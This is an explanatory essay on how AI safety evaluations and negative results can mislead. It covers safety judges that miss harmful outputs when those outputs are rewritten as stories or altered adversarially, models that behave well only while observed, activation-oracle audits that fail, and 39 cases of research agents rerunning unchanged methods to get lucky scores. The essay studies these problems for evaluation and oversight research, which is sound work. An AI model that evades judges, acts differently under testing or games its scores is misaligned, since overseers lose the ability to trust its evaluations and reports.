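### Judges that miss harmful outputs

A developer who tests a chatbot on thousands of dangerous requests can't read every answer, so a second model, called a safety judge, usually grades them. The judge's false-negative rate is the share of harmful answers it labels safe, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe answers it labels harmful.

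In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges: HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma, LLaMA Guard and WildGuard. They used 100 model outputs, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labeled harmful. They then had another language model rewrite the outputs as bullet points, formal news and stories, without changing the substance. To check that the rewriting had not removed the harm, they collected new human labels, which agreed with the old ones in at least 99% of cases.

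Bullet points made the judges slightly more accurate, and the news style had mixed effects. Stories caused the most trouble. The team also altered the outputs in three ways designed to mislead a judge, again leaving the harmful content in place. The false-negative rates were as follows:

| Judge | Original outputs | Rewritten as stories | Worst of the three adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
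| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original outputs but missed every harmful output under two of the three adversarial changes. HarmBench's judge was the most robust in that comparison, but its false-negative rate reached 94% under a much stronger version of one change. Ranking judges on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor way to choose one for use against an adversary.

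The sample had only 50 harmful outputs, so each one counts for two percentage points. The rise for HarmBench's judge on stories comes from 12 outputs, and the rise for WildGuard comes from five. The paper gives no error bars because the judges ran without randomness, but another 50 outputs might have given different rates. The adversarial results also assume an attacker who controls the model or can make it add misleading material to its answers. Eiras and colleagues think making a model add such material is feasible for at least some models, but they did not test it.

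The effect of a judge's errors on a safety score is simple to calculate. Let h be the true share of harmful outputs, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Then

measured harm = h × (1 − FNR) + (1 − h) × FPR

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful, and that the judge misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Measured harm is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 19.6%, close to the true rate. Now suppose that the chatbot adopts a more literary style, and the judge misses 34% of the harmful outputs. Measured harm is then 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 14.8%. The developer could report that harm had fallen by about a quarter, although 20% of outputs are still harmful.

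Someone who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

h = (measured harm − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

With the new rates, (0.148 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.34 − 0.02) gives the correct 20%. The old false-negative rate gives 14.5%, so a correction based on last year's validation of the judge would not help. The rates have to come from human labels on outputs like those being tested.

Judges can also exaggerate harm. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, the first judge in the example flags 2.9%, mostly false alarms. HarmBench's real false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14% on the stories, while its false-negative rate rose. For a chatbot with 20% harmful outputs, the measured rate would be 35.2% in the original style and 24.0% in stories. The second figure is closer to the true 20%, but only because the judge misses more than a third of the harmful outputs, which partly offsets its many false alarms.

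More recently, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, some built for safety and some general-purpose, in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but mostly did not change their verdicts when the context or the tester's definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. For example, a hospital and a children's game may need different rules about describing drug doses, but a judge that ignores its instructions would apply much the same rule to both. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) examines the settings that testers choose for a judge, and cites *Know Thy Judge*. Safety evaluation researchers have therefore noticed at least this ICBINB paper, though a citation does not show that any developer changed its tests.

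### Checks by outsiders

An independent team can sometimes settle a doubtful claim by running the system on a different test. VeLO is an optimizer, the part of a training program that decides how to adjust a model's weights at each step. Its developers trained it on thousands of machine-learning tasks rather than writing its rules by hand. The training used more than 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips. They presented VeLO as a general tool that needed no tuning and outperformed standard optimizers such as Adam.

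In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, another paper from the 2023 workshop, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested the learned optimizer VeLO on a public set of optimizer benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. They found that VeLO had a critical setting that users must tune for each problem, that its solutions were not necessarily better than those of competing optimizers, and that it did not reduce training error faster. The same kind of check is useful for safety claims, provided that outsiders have access to the system.

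In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

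METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

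That doubt about detection matters more than the agreement on the rating, as an invented example shows. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If it would also return "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, then the chance of high risk after a "low" result is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 6.6%

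The assessment has barely changed the odds that the risk is high. If it returned "low" only 5% of the time when the risk was high, a "low" result would reduce the chance of high risk to 0.6%. To support a claim of low risk, a developer must therefore show that its tests would have detected the risk if the claim were false. One way is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the tests catch it.

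A model that recognizes a test can defeat this check by behaving well only while observed. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) also discusses awareness in connection with fixed tests. OpenAI supplements those tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people look for misbehavior.

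The October review also has limits. Its three reviewers ran no tests, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the danger that models will speed up AI research, and its reviewers had much wider access to unpublished data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

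## What publishing failures adds and how it can mislead

METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public report left out. A research literature can mislead in the same way without anyone hiding anything, because researchers rarely write up methods that failed and peer reviewers rarely accept such papers. Statisticians call this distortion publication bias.

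### How missing failures distort the record

Suppose that 20 teams independently test a safeguard that does nothing. Each team declares success if chance alone would produce a result as good as its own less than 5% of the time. A team then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and the chance that at least one of the 20 reports a false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Chance alone would produce an average of one success in the 20 reports, so someone who reads them all can dismiss it. But someone who reads only the successful report sees a sound experiment with a small risk of error.

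The effect on a whole field depends on how many of the ideas tested are good. Suppose that teams all follow the rules and test 100 different safeguards, of which 10 work. If their tests detect a working safeguard 80% of the time and wrongly pass a useless one 5% of the time, they will find, on average, 8 real successes and 4.5 false ones. If journals publish only successes, 36% of the published safeguards will be useless.

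In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that the field should publish more negative results. They think reviewers rely too heavily on whether a method beats others on standard tests, which is a noisy measure of a paper's worth. They cite Varoquaux and Cheplygina, who found that in several Kaggle competitions the winner's gain was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Rewarding such gains also discourages replication and risky ideas. When failures stay unpublished, other teams spend money and computing time repeating them.

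Two of their examples are famous failures of established methods. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal in networks that read sequences fades over long stretches, and other researchers then designed a network to avoid this. Adversarial examples, such as the panda image that a classifier labels a gibbon, led to a field of robustness research. Karl and colleagues admit that failures of established methods already get published more easily, so these two cases are weaker evidence for the value of reporting a new idea that did not work.

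Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge a study's question and design without seeing its results. They call ICBINB a promising first step but think that one workshop a year for all of machine learning cannot give researchers a realistic chance of publishing important failures. This point still holds even though the series scheduled two editions in 2026, because one is limited to language models and the other to biology. Karl and colleagues argue from incentives and examples and did not measure how much effort publishing failures would save.

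### An experiment with records of failure

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) tested the benefit more directly by giving AI research agents records of earlier failures. After a failed attempt, a separate "curator" agent read the code and its output and wrote a short record of what the first agent had tried, why that failed, how widely the failure applied and what to try instead. In the open-ended part of the study, the next agent also had to say which records it was using or rejecting, and why, before it ran an experiment.

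The first part of the study used 38 scientific programming tasks that a program could grade:

| What the agent received | Tasks solved | Length of that material (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, first attempt | 12 | None |
| Nothing, fresh attempt | 12 | None |
| A record of one failure | 14 | 296 |
| Raw code and error output, over three attempts | 17 | 1,109 |
| One record that summarized three failures | 18 | 795 |

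In one task, the agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. Three attempts with neural networks ran out of time. The curator identified slow computation as the common cause and recommended a simple regression, which passed.

The records improved the results by only two tasks in one comparison and one task in another, and chance could easily produce differences this small. The last comparison is also uneven, because the agent with the summary got a fourth attempt after three failures. Including the curator's work, the summary method used about 101,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with 56,000 for raw feedback. Wang's claim that the method uses fewer tokens is true only of the material passed on.

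The results were more striking in the second part, on equations that describe how a current interacts with waves. Agents first built up 58 records, 43 of them about failures. Other agents then tackled three new problems. They solved none without records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. Wang's explanation is that a method that works on one equation often breaks on a related one, and the failure records showed where such methods break. On a different system of equations, agents solved two of four problems with an earlier version of the records and none without records.

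These numbers are very small, and for one of the three problems, the failure records also included a setting that had already worked on the same kind of starting condition. The experiment therefore supports publishing failures with a diagnosis and an alternative, as ICBINB asks authors to do, more than it supports publishing failures alone. The experiment also tested agents that had to consult a project's records, whereas human researchers can ignore a workshop's proceedings.

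### What safety researchers did with a failure

Published failures have already redirected some research on models' internals. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The paper reported that these oracles could uncover misalignment or secret knowledge that fine-tuning had put into a model. If that worked reliably, an auditor could find either one by questioning an oracle.

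Arya Jakkli then reported, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, that the oracles often gave vague or false answers. A later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many of the apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle works out what text surrounds the activation and answers from that text alone. On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles did about as well as guessing. One task was to recognize that a model had changed its answer to please the user, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.

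*Building better activation oracles*, by Jan Bauer, Adam Karvonen, Neel Nanda and others, addresses invented answers and vagueness, two of the faults that Jakkli had identified. Karvonen had helped develop the original method. The team also released a set of tests for oracles, so the negative report led to both an attempt to repair the method and a better way to measure whether repairs work.

In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, found another limit. Earlier oracles had all started from a clean model, but an auditor may not have one, since some unwanted behaviors emerge during a model's first training. The researchers therefore built one oracle from a model with a planted fixation on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk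 built into their own base model* gives approximate detection scores for the setting that worked best:

| Oracle built from | Score on food models | Score on submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| A clean model | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| A food model | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| A submarine model | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Each oracle almost always failed to detect its own fixation. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that training penalizes an oracle for mentioning anything common to all its examples, so it learns to treat the fixation as background. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a similar failure with models that hide a secret word. The main experiment used small models with strong fixations, which is a worst case. Still, an auditor who builds an oracle from the suspect model itself should not be reassured if the oracle finds nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues ask future studies to report this case.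 It is too early to know whether developers will change their audits.

Disclosing failed attempts also helps readers judge a success. In another August 2026 study, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had AI agents propose 1,601 methods for fixing alignment failures. According to MINT Research, a later check confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. An agent that does this 20 times has the same chance of a lucky success as the 20 teams with the useless safeguard had between them. None of the 39 became a reported result, but readers would not have known about the risk if the researchers had published only the best scores.

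### When reports of failure make AI look too weak

Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that publicizing failures can do harm. People cite the failures of weak or outdated models as limits of the technology itself, and are then unprepared for systems that no longer fail in those ways. This matters for safety because a government that believes models cannot do something dangerous has little reason to guard against it.

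A finding that a model can't do something goes out of date sooner than a finding that it can. If a model can write working malware, its successors probably can too. If a tester fails to get malware from a model, that result applies only to that model with the prompts and tools the tester tried. In 2023, someone who learned that GPT-4 had solved none of ten recent programming problems might have concluded that language models could only recite familiar code. By August 2026, AI agents were writing and running the training experiments in Chen's study.

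Bowman's objection applies less to reports of failed safeguards, because these reports make people more cautious about AI. They can still do harm if they lead developers to abandon a safeguard that would have worked with better tuning.

Authors can answer much of the objection by dating their claims, stating the conditions and diagnosing the cause, so that others can recheck the result in newer models. Jakkli's *Current activation oracles are hard to use* dates its claim with the word "current" and attributes the limitations to the training data and methods "rather than a fundamental ceiling". The Reversal Curse is also easier to recheck because its likely cause is known.

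The ICBINB format only partly secures such claims. ICBINB's 2026 call asked authors to end full papers with boundary conditions and told reviewers to assess how well authors discuss limitations. But it did not ask for the exact model version or the test date, and without these a reader cannot tell how old the finding is. Tiny papers needed no diagnosis. Authors could put further details in an appendix, but reviewers did not have to consider it. Requiring the model version and test date in the abstract would add one line.

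Even a careful paper can mislead when others cite it. Garikaparthi's headline figure for how much models overestimate task times applied to only two of the four models, and people who repeat the figure will probably leave that out.

### Why a null result is hard to trust

A test can find no effect (a null result) because the method does not work or because the test was poor. Suppose half of all proposed safeguards work, and a test falsely shows an effect for 5% of the useless ones. If the test detects 80% of the working safeguards, a safeguard with a null result has an 83% chance of being useless. If the test detects only 30%, the chance is 58%, not much higher than the 50% before the test.

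Bugs, poor tuning and small samples all lower the detection rate. Karl and colleagues reply, correctly, that such faults also affect positive results, but they accept that people associate coding errors mainly with negative results. An error is more likely to break a good method than to make a bad one look good, although leaked test data can make a bad method look good.

Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, show how far such faults can change a conclusion. They built a detector for deepfakes (faked videos of people's faces). It combined an ordinary image network with two components that analyze an image's frequencies, where faking can leave traces. Before testing it against simpler networks, they committed to studying it further only if it beat the best of them.

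On heavily compressed video, the detector scored 92.24, worse than the 95.90 of a plain network with a third as many parameters. The score is the percentage of pairs of one fake and one real video in which a detector rates the fake as more suspicious. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.66-point deficit ran from 2.0 to 5.4, so the deficit was unlikely to be due to chance.

Aliyev and Rustamov then audited their own experiment and found eight defects, four of which had worked against the frequency components. One part of the training objective was 40 to 120 times larger than the part that rewarded correct detection. The image network inside their detector had learned at a twentieth of the plain network's rate. In one variant, an abrupt change during training had pushed the weight on the frequency information almost to zero, and a design flaw had kept it there. Before the audit, they had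 taken the low weight to mean that the information was useless.

They retrained the frequency components with the plain network's settings and kept only two of the original training objectives, a main one for correct detection and a smaller one for estimating how compressed the video was. The new version scored 95.86, almost the same as the plain network. When they restored the old settings one at a time, only the low learning rate clearly lowered the score, by 4.07 points, and it did so again in two further runs. They had first concluded that the design was worse, but now they detected no difference.

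The second statement is also limited. The smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × standard error

Halving it takes about four times as much independent data. In this study it was 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the frequency components might still help or hurt by one point. Aliyev and Rustamov also did not tune the components separately. Because they did the audit themselves, they may have missed errors that an outsider would see. Still, most researchers who report a null result check it much less thoroughly, and a safety team that drops a safeguard after one failed trial could be making the mistake that Aliyev and Rustamov found in their audit.

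### The AI-written papers at the 2025 workshop

Aliyev and Rustamov could find their defects because they had the code and training logs. Workshop reviewers work mainly from a four-page paper, and an experiment at the April 2025 ICBINB workshop shows what they can miss.

The company Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes how they submitted three papers written by the system to the workshop, with the agreement of the organizers and ICLR's leadership. The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review papers that might be.

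One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two, on noisy labels and on detecting crop pests, scored too low to be accepted. The developers withdrew the successful paper after review, as agreed beforehand, because the field had no standards yet for publishing AI-generated research. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

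People chose the papers but did not edit them. For the successful one, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that they picked one of 25 ideas and then one of 24 write-ups. The score therefore reflects the system's best attempt rather than its typical one.

The paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system added a penalty for large changes in a network's internal representation from one input step to the next. This was meant to help the network evaluate new arithmetic expressions, but accuracy did not improve and training sometimes got worse. The reviewers liked the clear account of a surprising failure, but asked for a better reason to expect the penalty to work and for tests on other kinds of network.

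The developers' examination found more serious problems. About 57% of the test expressions also appeared in the training data, because the system had drawn both at random without checking for duplicates. This overlap could hide a real benefit from the penalty. If the penalty raised accuracy on new expressions by 10 points and did nothing for repeated ones, the measured gain would be only 4.3 points. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with inventing the type of network it used, although that type dates from 1997, and its interpretation of one graph was wrong.

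The text also left unclear where the penalty applied. The system applied it to the representation of each input symbol, but readers could easily think it acted on the network's hidden state (its memory). In the two reviews that the developers published, one reviewer made this mistake despite reporting being confident, and the other said they might have misunderstood central parts. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlap between training and test data.

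A version of the developers' article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* on 26 March 2026. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on automated research cite the paper's success in peer review as one reason for holding the event, which has a track for AI-led papers.

The case shows that a negative result can pass review despite a flaw that undermines it, because a plausible explanation for a failure looks much the same whether or not the experiment was sound. But this was a single paper at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and nobody examined the code of the human-written papers or of comparable positive results in the same way, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. A 2025 system's record of one success in three is also not a guide to what its successors can do.

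With access to the code, a reviewer could have found the duplicates by writing a few lines of their own. Karl and colleagues argue that open, usable code matters even more for negative results than for positive ones, because readers need to rule out a faulty implementation. The 2026 ICBINB call listed reproducibility among its criteria and recommended a reproducibility statement, but did not require authors to submit code.
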